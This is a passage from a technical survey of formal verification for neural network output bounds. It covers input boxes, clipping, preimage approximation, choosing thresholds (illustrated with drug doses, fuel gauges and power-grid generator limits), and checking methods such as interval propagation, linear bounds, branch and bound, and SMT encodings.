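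Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that such boxes contain almost no new images. They studied MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. For each digit, they measured the distance between every pair of images, meaning the largest difference at any one pixel. The smallest distance they found was well above 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. So a box of that size around one image of a 3 contains no other image of a 3 from the collection. Even if a tool verified the boxes around all the training images, the proofs would cover 0% of the test images.

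Larger boxes do not solve the problem, because they soon contain adversarial examples. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and its nearest training image. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 away from the training image, closer than the test image is. Any box around the training image wide enough to include the test image would also include the adversarial example.

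One proposal is to describe the inputs by what happens inside the network. Each digit has a neural activation pattern, which lists the ReLU neurons that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. The input set for a digit is every image that follows its pattern. For the digit 1, a verification tool proved that the network classifies all such images as a 1. The set contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, compared with between 71% and 82% for the other digits.

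The pattern also helps when combined with a box. Seven MNIST images from the competition had known adversarial examples within 0.05. Once Geng and colleagues excluded inputs that didn't follow the pattern, the network was robust for all seven, and it remained robust for six of them at 0.3.

But this input set depends on the network under test, so it changes when retraining changes the weights. An image can also follow the pattern for 1 without being a 1. One test image labelled 7 follows it, a mismatch that Geng and colleagues attribute to poor labelling. Excluding adversarial examples from the input set also does not stop anyone from feeding them to the network. A limit taken from a sensor or an operating manual has none of these weaknesses.

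*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for patterns that constrain as few neurons as possible, since these can cover larger regions of inputs. It calls small boxes around data points an "extremely overfitted" specification. This seems too harsh, because small boxes are useful for checking whether a slight disturbance can change the answer for a known image, and they don't need to contain other images for that. A system could also draw and check a new box around each image as it arrives, but this would be far too slow for a moving vehicle if each check needed a time limit like the ten minutes that Geng and colleagues allowed for MNIST.

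Robustness around sample images does not show that a classifier is safe in general, because it covers only inputs near those images. Proving that the output stays within fixed thresholds over a whole operating range avoids this problem, but only for tasks in which the same thresholds suit every input in the range.

### Clipping inputs to the box

Whatever the box, real inputs may fall outside it. A program can prevent them from reaching the network by clipping, which replaces a value below aᵢ with aᵢ and a value above bᵢ with bᵢ. For one variable this is

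clip(x) = min(max(x, a), b) = a + ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − b).

The second form shows that clipping is a small ReLU network, which a developer can place in front of the original network ν. If ν is safe on the box, the combined network is safe for every real input, because clipping ensures that ν receives only points in the box.

An output within the thresholds may still be wrong. Suppose a network recommends a drug dose for patients weighing 40 to 120 kilograms, with a proof that the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams. If a child weighs 15 kilograms, the program changes the weight to 40, the minimum in the box, and the network recommends 8 milligrams. That might be the right dose for a patient of 40 kilograms, but it could be a severe overdose for the child.

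Clipping also hides changes beyond the limit. If temperature is clipped at 40 °C, the network receives a steady 40 while the actual reading rises from 41 to 90 °C, so its output does not respond to the rise. A program that clips should therefore report that it has done so, and in many systems it should also hand control to a person or a simpler backup. EASA's request for monitoring of the ODD serves the same purpose.

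Clipping also does not enforce a relation between inputs. The thermometer pair (1, 0) lies in the unit square, so clipping leaves it unchanged. If a proof assumes that the two readings agree to within 0.1, the program needs to check their difference separately.

### Starting from the thresholds

So far the box came first. One can also fix the thresholds and look for all the inputs that respect them. This set is the preimage of the thresholds:

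{x ∈ I : l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h}.

The two-input network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the previous section is unsafe on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] with thresholds [0, 1.5]. Its preimage is the part of the square where x₁ ≤ 0.75, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5, which is about 86% of the square. The largest box inside the preimage, with x₁ from −1 to 0.5 and x₂ from −1 to 1, covers 75% of the square. An engineer who uses a box therefore has to exclude some inputs on which the network is safe.

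Computing the preimage exactly is usually infeasible for larger networks. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Practical methods therefore approximate the preimage. An inner approximation contains only inputs that keep the output within the thresholds, but it may miss some. An outer approximation contains all such inputs and possibly others.

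*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes PREMAP2, a method that computes both inner and outer approximations. For the upper threshold, it finds a linear function L(x) that never exceeds h − ν(x) in the box. Where L(x) ≥ 0, the output respects the threshold, so these inputs form an inner approximation, cut from the box by a flat boundary. A second linear function, which never falls below h − ν(x), gives an outer approximation. The lower threshold works the same way with ν(x) − l, and an input must meet both conditions.

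The first approximation may be poor, because one flat boundary rarely follows the network closely. PREMAP2 then picks a ReLU neuron that is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, and handles the two cases separately. Within each case the neuron is exactly linear, so the linear functions usually fit better. The method repeats this until the inner approximation fills a target share of the preimage, usually 90%. It can also stop earlier with a smaller but still valid set. PREMAP2 improves on the original PREMAP mainly by choosing better neurons to split and skipping unnecessary, time-consuming calculations.

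Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP and PREMAP2 on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs. The input box let every pixel in a small rectangular patch take any value, as if someone had put a sticker on the sign, and kept all other pixels fixed. They looked for the patches that leave the classification unchanged. For a network in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, PREMAP reached the 90% target within ten minutes in 50% of cases and PREMAP2 in 85%. For a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the shares were 36% and 70%.

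The gains were larger on some control tasks. For a simulated lunar lander, PREMAP covered 49% of the preimage in the ten minutes allowed, while PREMAP2 reached its target of 75% in 30 seconds. On another task, *dubinsrejoin*, PREMAP covered almost none of the preimage in ten minutes, and PREMAP2 covered only about 47%.

Every input in the inner approximation is proven to meet the output condition, but the share of the preimage it covers is estimated from random samples, so Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals. They also let users give more weight to likelier inputs. This weighting works badly when the box is too wide. In an experiment on predicted incomes, the limits from earlier work by Boetius and colleagues were so loose that very few samples fell where people's data lie. Björklund and colleagues had to move the limits closer to those of the data.

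Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to get a result made of boxes, which are easier to read and use. They sample inputs, record which ones meet the output condition, and train decision trees to separate the two groups. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. If a box appears to contain only acceptable inputs, the method checks at least ln δ / ln R random samples from it, drawing new ones if necessary, and discards the box if any sample fails. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share R of an accepted box is then acceptable. For R = 99.9% and 95% confidence, this takes 2,995 samples. An accepted box may still contain violations, so this method does not establish threshold safety, but the box is a good candidate to check with a tool that can.

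*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks whose outputs serve as evidence that a controlled system stays safe. During training, an approximate preimage shows where the required conditions fail. A separate formal check of the finished network provides the guarantee.

An engineer can use a preimage to set the operating limits, because EASA lets a component's ranges be narrower than the system's. But the preimage describes the inputs for which this network's output stays within the thresholds, and the system may have to handle others. If the lander must handle speeds outside the preimage, the developer has to retrain the network or give those cases to another controller.

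## Choosing the output thresholds

The box describes the inputs a network has to handle, and the thresholds l and h set the range of outputs that people can accept. A proof rules out only absurd outputs if l and h are too far apart, and the network fails because of harmless outputs if they are too close together. A developer can always make a failing network pass by widening the thresholds, so the reasons for choosing them, like the reasons for choosing the box, must not depend on the network.

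### Equipment, training labels and system limits

The clearest thresholds come from equipment. A valve opens between 0 and 100%, a motor has a maximum torque, and a generator has a minimum and a maximum output. The manufacturer states these figures before anyone trains a network.

Pulina and Tacchella based their output thresholds on their training labels. Their network predicts one coordinate of a robot hand's position from six joint angles. All 141 training examples came from a region they considered safe for the arm, where this coordinate runs from −0.35 to 0.35 metres. They therefore expected the network's predictions to stay within that range.

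Thresholds taken from the labels leave no margin for the network's error. In cross-validation, its median error was 2 centimetres and its largest was 12.3. With thresholds of ±0.35 metres, an error of 1 centimetre can push the prediction past the threshold when the hand is at 0.345 metres. The labels also cover only the examples, not every combination of joint angles in the box. If some other combination puts the real hand at 0.5 metres, even a perfectly accurate network is unsafe under these thresholds.

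Often the limit applies to a whole system in which other components add errors after the network, so the developer has to leave a margin for those errors. Suppose a patient must receive between 2 and 10 milligrams of a drug. The program rounds the network's output to the nearest 0.1 milligrams, which changes it by up to 0.05, and the pump then delivers up to 3% more or less than the rounded amount. The largest dose that an output y can produce is 1.03(y + 0.05), which is at most 10 if y is at most 9.658. The smallest is 0.97(y − 0.05), which is at least 2 if y is at least 2.112. Rounding inwards gives the thresholds l = 2.12 and h = 9.65.

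This calculation assumes that all the errors take their worst values together. Engineers sometimes combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of 0.5 milligrams for errors of 0.3 and 0.4, instead of 0.7. Rare combinations of errors can exceed the smaller margin, so even with a certain proof about the network, it is only probable that the patient's dose stays within its limit.

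### Networks that act and networks that estimate

The consequences of a violation depend on how the output is used. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) mention controllers whose out-of-range outputs could lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. For networks like these, crossing the threshold is itself the hazard, so threshold safety rules it out directly.

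Pulina and Tacchella's network predicts the hand's position but does not move the hand. If it predicts 0.6 metres while the hand is at 0.3, the hand stays where it is. The error can cause harm if another program relies on the prediction, for instance to decide whether a person may stand nearby. But a prediction within the thresholds can be just as wrong. For a hand at 0.3 metres, a prediction of −0.3 is within the thresholds but off by 60 centimetres.

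For an estimating network, it is therefore more useful to limit the error. If f(x) is the correct value, the requirement is

|ν(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the box.

If the network's output must stay within ε of a target function f, the thresholds are f(x) − ε and f(x) + ε, which vary with the input x. Checking them requires some description of f throughout the box, and people often train a network because they have no formula for f.

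If a description of the correct outputs exists, it can be rough. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the inputs into tiles and, for each tile, compares an interval containing the correct values with one containing the network's outputs. If the correct values lie in [2.0, 2.1] and the outputs in [1.95, 2.2], the output is at most 0.2 too high and at most 0.15 too low, so the error in that tile is at most 0.2.

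### Loose and tight thresholds

Suppose a network steers a delivery van. The van has to turn its wheels by up to 30 degrees to park, so a developer might choose thresholds of ±30 degrees, which are also the mechanical limits of the steering. A proof that the output stays within these thresholds would be almost no evidence that the van is safe at 80 kilometres per hour, where turning the wheels 30 degrees could overturn it. Thresholds of ±5 degrees would make the proof much stronger evidence of safety on a fast road, but a network that parks correctly would fail the check.

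A developer can also widen the thresholds until the tool finds a proof, as Pulina and Tacchella did when they went from ±0.35 to ±0.575 metres. The proof establishes that the network's output stays within the wider thresholds for every input in the box. Whether a prediction 22.5 centimetres outside the range of the labels is acceptable still depends on who uses it and for what.

### Computing the range instead of testing a pair

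A developer can compute the true output range [m, M] instead of testing chosen thresholds. The endpoints m and M are the tightest thresholds that can be proved. Dutta and colleagues defined this task with a tolerance δ. The result must be an interval [ℓ, u] that contains every output, with u at most δ above M and ℓ at most δ below m.

The tool Sherlock finds u by alternating between a local and a global search. The local search starts at some input and moves in directions that increase the output until it finds no further improvement. The global search then uses an exact solver to check whether any input in the whole set gives an output at least δ higher. If one does, the local search resumes from there. Otherwise, u is the best output so far plus δ. Every successful global search raises the output by at least δ, so the procedure must eventually stop. Sherlock finds ℓ the same way, moving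 downwards.

Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons, which they had trained to stabilise a simulated system. With each input between −0.5 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.001, Sherlock computed an output range of [−2.68772, 3.00263]. If a motor accepted only commands from −3 to 3, this controller would be unsafe, because its true maximum is at least 3.00163. A yes-or-no check would also report this failure, but the range shows that the output exceeds the upper threshold by less than 0.003 and stays more than 0.3 above the lower one.

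If a tool can only check whether a given threshold holds, a developer can find the output range by bisection. If an upper threshold of 8 passes and one of 0 fails, the developer tries 4, then 2 or 6, and so on. Ten checks narrow the uncertainty from 8 to less than 0.01. Dutta and colleagues used this method to compare Sherlock with Reluplex, an early verification tool. Sherlock found the ranges of six small test networks in under ten minutes each, while Reluplex could not find four of those ranges within an hour.

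Testing one pair of thresholds usually takes less work than computing the exact output range, because a rough bound, which is quicker to compute, may be enough. To save time, *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) replaces the network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals. The smaller network's range always contains the original network's range but may be wider.

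Thresholds taken from a network's own output range are useless as a safety requirement. If l and h are set to the network's minimum output m and maximum output M over the box, every network is safe, including one with random weights. The range can still help an engineer design the next component or check whether retraining has changed the extremes.

### Thresholds that move with the input

A delivery van needs steering limits that narrow as its speed rises. The network's output ν(x) must then satisfy l(x) ≤ ν(x) ≤ h(x) for every x in the box, where the lower limit l and upper limit h depend on the input. If h is linear or is itself a small ReLU network, a tool for constant thresholds can still check the upper limit, because ν(x) − h(x) is the output of a combined network and must not exceed 0. For a drug with a maximum dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight w, the condition is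 ν(x) − 0.1w ≤ 0, which requires only one extra connection, from the weight input to the output. This check applies the exact limit for each weight, whereas dividing patients into weight bands gives everyone in a band the same limit.

Some applications need only one threshold, which varies with the input. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) describes how to build a network that approximates a known function f and never falls below it, so the lower threshold is l(x) = f(x). This suits the braking distance of a self-driving vehicle, where wasting space with a long estimate is better than risking a crash with a short one. The paper also lists as an application the maximum load that a structure can carry, but overestimating is dangerous there, so a developer would need a network that never exceeds f.

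Thresholds that move with the input can also come from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If a network has the constant K, its outputs at two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 18 networks whose design guarantees a constant of 1. Running such a network at one point c is enough to set thresholds for every other point, because the output at distance r from c must lie within r of ν(c). On a graph, these thresholds form a cone that widens away from c. The output is guaranteed to stay within them, so they are good for testing whether a verification tool gives the right answer, but they do not express what any application needs.

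### Zakrzewski's fuel gauge

The most complete early treatment of moving thresholds comes from work on aircraft fuel gauges. The amount of fuel in a tank depends on the position and tilt of the fuel's surface, which three numbers can describe. Gauging software traditionally finds the amount in a look-up table and interpolates between the entries. Such tables grow quickly with the number of inputs. A table for five inputs with 20 values each needs 3.2 million entries, whereas a network with five inputs and 50 hidden neurons needs 351 weights and biases. Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, filed in 1999, describes how to prove that a network can replace the table.

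The patent mainly argues that the aviation industry already accepts look-up tables, so a network that provably stays close to an approved table should be no harder to certify. However, a table's smallest and largest outputs are just its smallest and largest entries, because interpolation never gives a value outside the range of the values at the corners of the surrounding cell, while a network's smallest and largest outputs can't be read directly from its weights.

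Zakrzewski begins with a rectangular domain, which is an input box. The software clips inputs to this domain, as it does for the table. A grid divides the domain into small cells, and the program runs the network at every corner. To cover the inputs between the corners, it computes a Lipschitz constant from the weights. For a network with one layer of m logistic neurons, one valid choice is

K = ¼ (|c₁|·‖a₁‖ + … + |cₘ|·‖aₘ‖).

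Here cⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, ‖aⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared input weights, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function.

For example, a network with a single input and K = 5 might output 2 at both ends of a cell of width 0.01. At a distance t from the left end, the output is then at most 2 + 5t, based on the left end, and at most 2 + 5(0.01 − t), based on the right. These limits cross in the middle of the cell, at 2 + 5 × 0.005 = 2.025, so the output cannot exceed 2.025. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 1.975, so the output stays within 0.025 of 2 throughout the cell.

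For cells with more dimensions, Zakrzewski takes the average ȳ of the corner values and proves that

ȳ − K·D ≤ ν(x) ≤ ȳ + K·D,

where D is the largest possible average distance from a point in the cell to its corners. With one input, D is half the width. For a square cell with sides of 0.01 it is about 0.0085, so with K = 5 the slack grows from 0.025 to 0.043. The lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all the cells give an output bound for the whole domain.

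A finer grid reduces the slack but needs many more runs. With 101 points along each of five axes, the program has to run the network about 10.5 billion times, so the method suits networks with few inputs.

Up to this point, Zakrzewski's result has the same form as the 2010 definition, except that the program computes the two limits instead of taking them from the user. The patent gives the steps as a flowchart for a computer program, so the 2010 paper was probably not the first to check such a property automatically.

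A fuel gauge is an estimating network, so Zakrzewski also bounds the difference ν(x) − φ(x), where φ(x) is the value from the trusted table. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) outlines how to do this by measuring the difference at the grid points and using the maximum rates of change of both functions to bound it between those points. If both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 5, their difference can change at a rate of up to 10, which gives a slack of 0.05 in the cell of width 0.01.

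This is usually too pessimistic, because a network that imitates a table rises and falls with it. The patent obtains tighter limits by also comparing slopes at the corners. The program then needs to know only how fast the slopes themselves can change. Suppose that, at both ends of the same cell, the network reads 0.001 more than the table and has the same slope. Between two entries, a table with one input is a straight line, so its slope is constant. If the network's slope changes at a rate of at most 20, the patent's formula gives a slack of

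½ × 20 × ½ × 0.01² = 0.0005.

The difference therefore stays between 0.0005 and 0.0015 throughout the cell. Halving the cell's width would cut this slack to a quarter. The table's slope can jump where two of its cells meet, so the grid has to include those boundaries.

If E₁ is the lowest lower limit and E₂ the highest upper limit on the difference ν(x) − φ(x) over all cells, then φ(x) + E₁ ≤ ν(x) ≤ φ(x) + E₂ for every input x in the domain. These thresholds change with the correct reading, φ(x).

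Zakrzewski extends the method to a network that estimates the fuel from noisy sensors. A simulation calculates the sensor readings from the state of the tank, such as its tilt, temperature and acceleration. The network receives these readings plus bounded noise. The grid method bounds the error without noise, and the noise can increase that error by at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the size of the noise. With a constant of 5 and noise of up to 0.002, the increase is at most 0.01.

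This guarantee depends on how accurate the simulation is. Zakrzewski suggests assuming more noise than the sensors produce, to cover differences between simulated and real readings, and accepts that certifying the network may require certifying the simulation and the sensors too.

Later work applies the same reasoning without a trusted table. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) uses measured examples of a real system to bound a network's error. Suppose every input lies within a distance r of some example, the measurements are accurate to within c, and the network's largest error on the examples is e. If the network and the system have Lipschitz constants γ and K, the network's error is at most c + e + (K + γ)r on every input. Nobody knows the real system exactly, so the developer has to assume a value for K.

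Restricting inputs to the grid points also avoids the problem of inputs between them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, combines a network with a look-up table so that the output is correct at every point of a discretised domain. For two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, this reduced software size by factors of almost 1,000 and more than 10. The guarantee extends to continuous measurements only if the program first rounds them to grid points and the rounding does no harm.

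### Generator limits in power grids

Grid operators regularly decide how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading equipment. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. Solving it for many scenarios takes a long time, so researchers train networks to predict the solution from the loads, the amounts of power that consumers draw. When a network's outputs become instructions to generators, the generators' limits are natural thresholds.

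In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) used a simplified linear model of the grid. In their input box, each load varies independently from 60% to 100% of its maximum. They left out higher loads because the problem often has no solution at those loads. They compared the worst violation of a generator limit among 100,000 sampled inputs with the worst anywhere in the box, which they calculated exactly. The table shows averages over five neural networks for each of four test grids. A bus is a connection point in the grid.

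| Test grid | Maximum total load (MW) | Worst violation in samples (MW) | Worst violation in the box (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 39 buses | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

For the 118-bus grid, the worst violation is almost a quarter of the total load and 6.7 times the worst violation in the samples. The largest violation on a test input averaged only 8.2 megawatts. A check against the generator limits would return "unsafe" whether the excess was 2.8 megawatts or 3,658.5 megawatts.

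In about half the cases, the worst violation occurred at the slack generator, which makes up any difference between demand and the output of the other generators. The network does not predict this generator's output, but the solver can still check it because it is a linear function of the loads and the network's outputs.

The worst inputs lay at the edges of the box. When Venzke and colleagues checked three of the grids only for loads between 68% and 92%, all the worst cases fell to less than a fifth of their original size. They recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than it will have to handle. The operator then keeps the range that the grid needs, and the network's weakest region lies outside it.

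Training can also reduce the worst case directly. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports a reduction of at least 25% after adding violations of the generator limits to the training loss. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues penalise both the violations at the training examples and a guaranteed bound on the violation over the whole box. They use the full nonlinear equations for alternating current and grids of up to 793 buses, again with loads from 60% to 100%.

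After training, a bisection search finds an upper limit on the worst violation. If the verification tool proves that the violation cannot exceed a trial value, that value becomes the new upper limit. If the tool finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the search tries a larger value. The final limit is always proven, but it may be far above the true worst case.

One of Giraud and colleagues' networks for the largest grid predicts voltages, which are then used to calculate the power of each generator. After ordinary training, the proven bound on the violation of generator power limits was 3,820 units, where a unit is a fixed reference amount of power. The largest violation among 5,000 test inputs was 0.75 units. With the new training, the proven bound fell to 4.66, while the largest violation in the tests barely changed, at 0.76. The figure of 3,820 is probably due more to loose bounds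 than to the network itself, since Giraud and colleagues stopped the search after five minutes.

They write that they verified all the operating constraints, meaning that they computed a guaranteed limit on every violation. Only a few of these limits are zero. One is for generator voltages on the 118-bus grid, in a network that predicts the generator settings directly, so those outputs satisfy threshold safety.

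A remaining violation matters more for some quantities than for others. A program can clamp a generator's setting to its limits, but voltages elsewhere and flows through the lines depend on the state of the whole grid, so nobody can set them directly. On the largest grid, the new training reduced the proven upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be too high for widespread use.

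### Degrees of violation

Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, propose a method for classifiers that replaces the single division between safe and unsafe with several levels. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, the vehicle may still slow down, but mistaking it for a speed limit could be disastrous. The user therefore groups together categories that can tolerably be confused with one another. A network that fails the strict test but always chooses a category in the correct group counts as "abstract safe".

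Marzari and colleagues tested this on 50 small photographs of animals and vehicles, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 2/255 of its full range. The strict test found the network safe for 27 images and unsafe for 11, and ran out of time on the other 12. When the network only had to tell animals from vehicles, 18 of the remaining 23 images passed, one failed and four were undecided. The coarser test leaves fewer cases undecided because a rough output bound that cannot separate a cat from a dog may still separate both from a truck.

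They also tested a network with numeric outputs, which sets the forward and turning speeds of a simulated robot that follows a person. They divided the speeds into classes using one strict and one relaxed set of thresholds. When the person walks towards the robot, for example, it should back away quickly without turning, but backing away slowly while turning is tolerable. In this situation, the network's outputs stayed within the relaxed thresholds when the camera image had bright patches or random noise, but a simulated sensor fault made the network unsafe, whereas an ordinary check would have classed all three cases as unsafe.

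For a single numeric output, the levels are nested intervals. A developer might call doses from 2 to 10 milligrams safe, other doses from 1 to 12 tolerable, and anything else unsafe. Each interval defines an ordinary threshold safety check, and one output bound may prove that the dose stays between 1 and 12 milligrams without proving that it stays between 2 and 10.

Grouping matters less for numerical outputs than for categories, because the distances between numbers are already defined. Somebody has to decide whether a cat is closer to a dog than to a truck, but 11 milligrams is closer to 10 than 15 is. The power-grid studies report the size of the worst violation, which already grades networks more finely than a few levels can. Levels are useful where the consequences change abruptly, for instance if doses above 12 milligrams damage the liver.

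A network's level depends only on its worst output over the box. A network that recommends 11 milligrams for one patient in a million gets the same level as one that does so for every second patient. The user must fix the levels before the check, because adding a tolerable level after a failure amounts to widening the thresholds.

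## How the condition is checked, and what it costs

Given the box and the thresholds, a program can check the condition and return one of three answers. "Safe" means the program has proved that l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every input x in the box. "Unsafe" comes with a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it once. "Unknown" means the program has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

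A checker is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe" and never "unknown". Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Soundness matters more because a false "safe" can get someone hurt. Many checkers are sound but give up completeness for speed. Complete checkers often hit a time limit in practice, because a full check can take centuries.

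### Interval propagation

The quickest sound method is interval propagation, which computes an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take on the box. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The upper limit does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

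Take the network from the earlier example,

ν(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and the output bound is [0, 4]. The true output range is only [0, 2]. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), but interval propagation treats them as independent and adds the two maxima, as if x₂ could be 1 and −1 at once.

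With thresholds [0, 3], the answer is therefore "unknown". The lower end of the output bound is 0, which proves that the output never falls below the lower threshold, but the bound doesn't show whether the output can exceed 3. An output bound can show that a network is unsafe only if the whole bound lies outside the thresholds, in which case every input is a counterexample.

Splitting the box gives tighter bounds. If x₂ runs from 0 to 1, then x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 2] and x₁ − x₂ in [−2, 1], so the output lies between 0 and 2 + 1 = 3. By symmetry, the half with x₂ from −1 to 0 also gives [0, 3]. Both halves are safe for the thresholds [0, 3], so the network is safe on the whole square.

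Splitting x₁ at 0 does not tighten the overall bound. The half with negative x₁ gives [0, 2], but in the other half both sums lie in [−1, 2], so the bound is still [0, 4]. The overestimate comes from x₂, which has opposite signs in the two sums, and this split leaves the interval of x₂ as wide as before. A checker therefore needs a good rule for choosing which input to split.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid much of the overestimate by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. Each neuron gets two linear functions of the inputs, one that never exceeds its value and one that never falls below it. A weighted sum is already linear, so only the activation function needs an approximation. If the sum y entering a ReLU neuron can range from a negative number p to a positive number q, then

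λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ q(y − p)/(q − p), for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. If y cannot change sign on the box, ReLU is linear there, so it needs no approximation.

In the worked network, p = −2 and q = 2 for both neurons, so ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

ν(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The variable x₂ cancels, and the largest value of x₁ + 2 on the square is 3. With λ = 0, the lower limit is 0. These limits prove, without any splitting, that the output stays within the thresholds [0, 3].

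With thresholds [0, 2.5], a check with linear bounds also returns "unknown". The upper bound reaches 3 at (1, 0), which is above the 2.5 threshold, but the network outputs only 2 there. The point is therefore a spurious counterexample, which the checker can detect by running the network on it.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes the linear bounds layer by layer until only the inputs remain. An extension called α-CROWN also adjusts the slope λ of each neuron's lower bound to tighten the result. For example, if y ranges from −1 to 9, the line with λ = 1 is at most 1 below ReLU(y), while the line with λ = 0 can be 9 below it.

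The advantage of linear bounds over plain intervals grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split networks across two graphics processors (GPUs), which forced them to use intervals instead of linear bounds for some of the inner neurons. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 for a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers. The wider bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose would rarely prove that the output stays within a useful threshold.

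Approximating each neuron separately limits how tight linear bounds can get. In the worked network, the two neurons with sums y₁ and y₂ also satisfy the joint bound

ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1,

which gives the exact maximum of 2. Adding the separate lines gives only x₁ + 2, because the two neurons reach their upper lines at different inputs: the first at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the second at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Joint bounds take much longer to compute, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small set of neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that other tools use to decide where to split.

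### Branch and bound

In branch and bound, the checker first bounds the output over the whole box. If that bound does not prove that the output stays within the thresholds, the checker splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It continues until every part is proved safe or one contains a counterexample. The parts form a tree with the original problem at the root.

A checker can split the box, as above, or split a ReLU neuron into its active and inactive cases, as PREMAP2 does. Splitting a neuron removes its approximation error.

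Suppose the upper threshold h is 2, the worked network's true maximum output. The linear bound on the whole square is 3, so the checker splits the first neuron. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, only the second neuron contributes, and the output is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the upper bound is still 3, so the checker splits the second neuron too. The output is then either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2 on the square. These five bound calculations prove that the output never exceeds h. If h is 1.5 instead, the case in which the output equals 2x₁ yields the counterexample (1, 0).

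Splitting ReLU neurons makes the method complete, because a network with K of them has at most 2ᴷ combinations of cases. In each combination the network is linear, so linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can find its exact maximum and minimum. That limit passes a million combinations at 20 neurons and a quadrillion at 50, so a checker is practical only if its bounds settle most combinations without checking each one separately.

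Zhou and colleagues developed *Clip-and-Verify*, which shrinks the box to settle more cases. For the thresholds [0, 2.5], the upper line is x₁ + 2, so ν(x) can exceed 2.5 only where x₁ > 0.5. The checker can discard the rest of the square and recompute the bounds on what remains. Both sums now lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new upper line is 1.6x₁ + 0.8. Its maximum is 2.4, which is below 2.5, so the checker has proved the upper threshold without any splitting.

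In some tests, this reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. A related method, which tightens the bounds of individual neurons, took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even though it was limited to ten iterations, and had similar accuracy.

Skipping parts of the tree also saves time. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that further splitting rarely reduces the margin by which a bound passes or fails. In each of five image-classifying networks, at least 96.6% of the steps down the tree left this margin the same or higher. Ordinary branch and bound calculates a bound at every step, but their method splits several neurons at once and jumps down the tree until a bound succeeds. It then searches back up for the highest point on that path where a bound succeeds, since a proof there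 covers everything below it.

### Exact encodings

A complete checker can also translate the whole network into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. Bollig gives the translation into logic. A ReLU neuron with sum z and output y becomes

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The checker adds the equations for the weighted sums, the limits of the input box, and the violation it is looking for, such as ν(x) > h. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints, combining a search over the "or" choices with linear programming. A solution contains a counterexample, while a proof that no solution exists shows that the output never exceeds h within the box. A second query checks the lower threshold. Some tools, such as NeuralSAT, also record combinations of ReLU cases they have shown to be impossible, to avoid trying them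 again.

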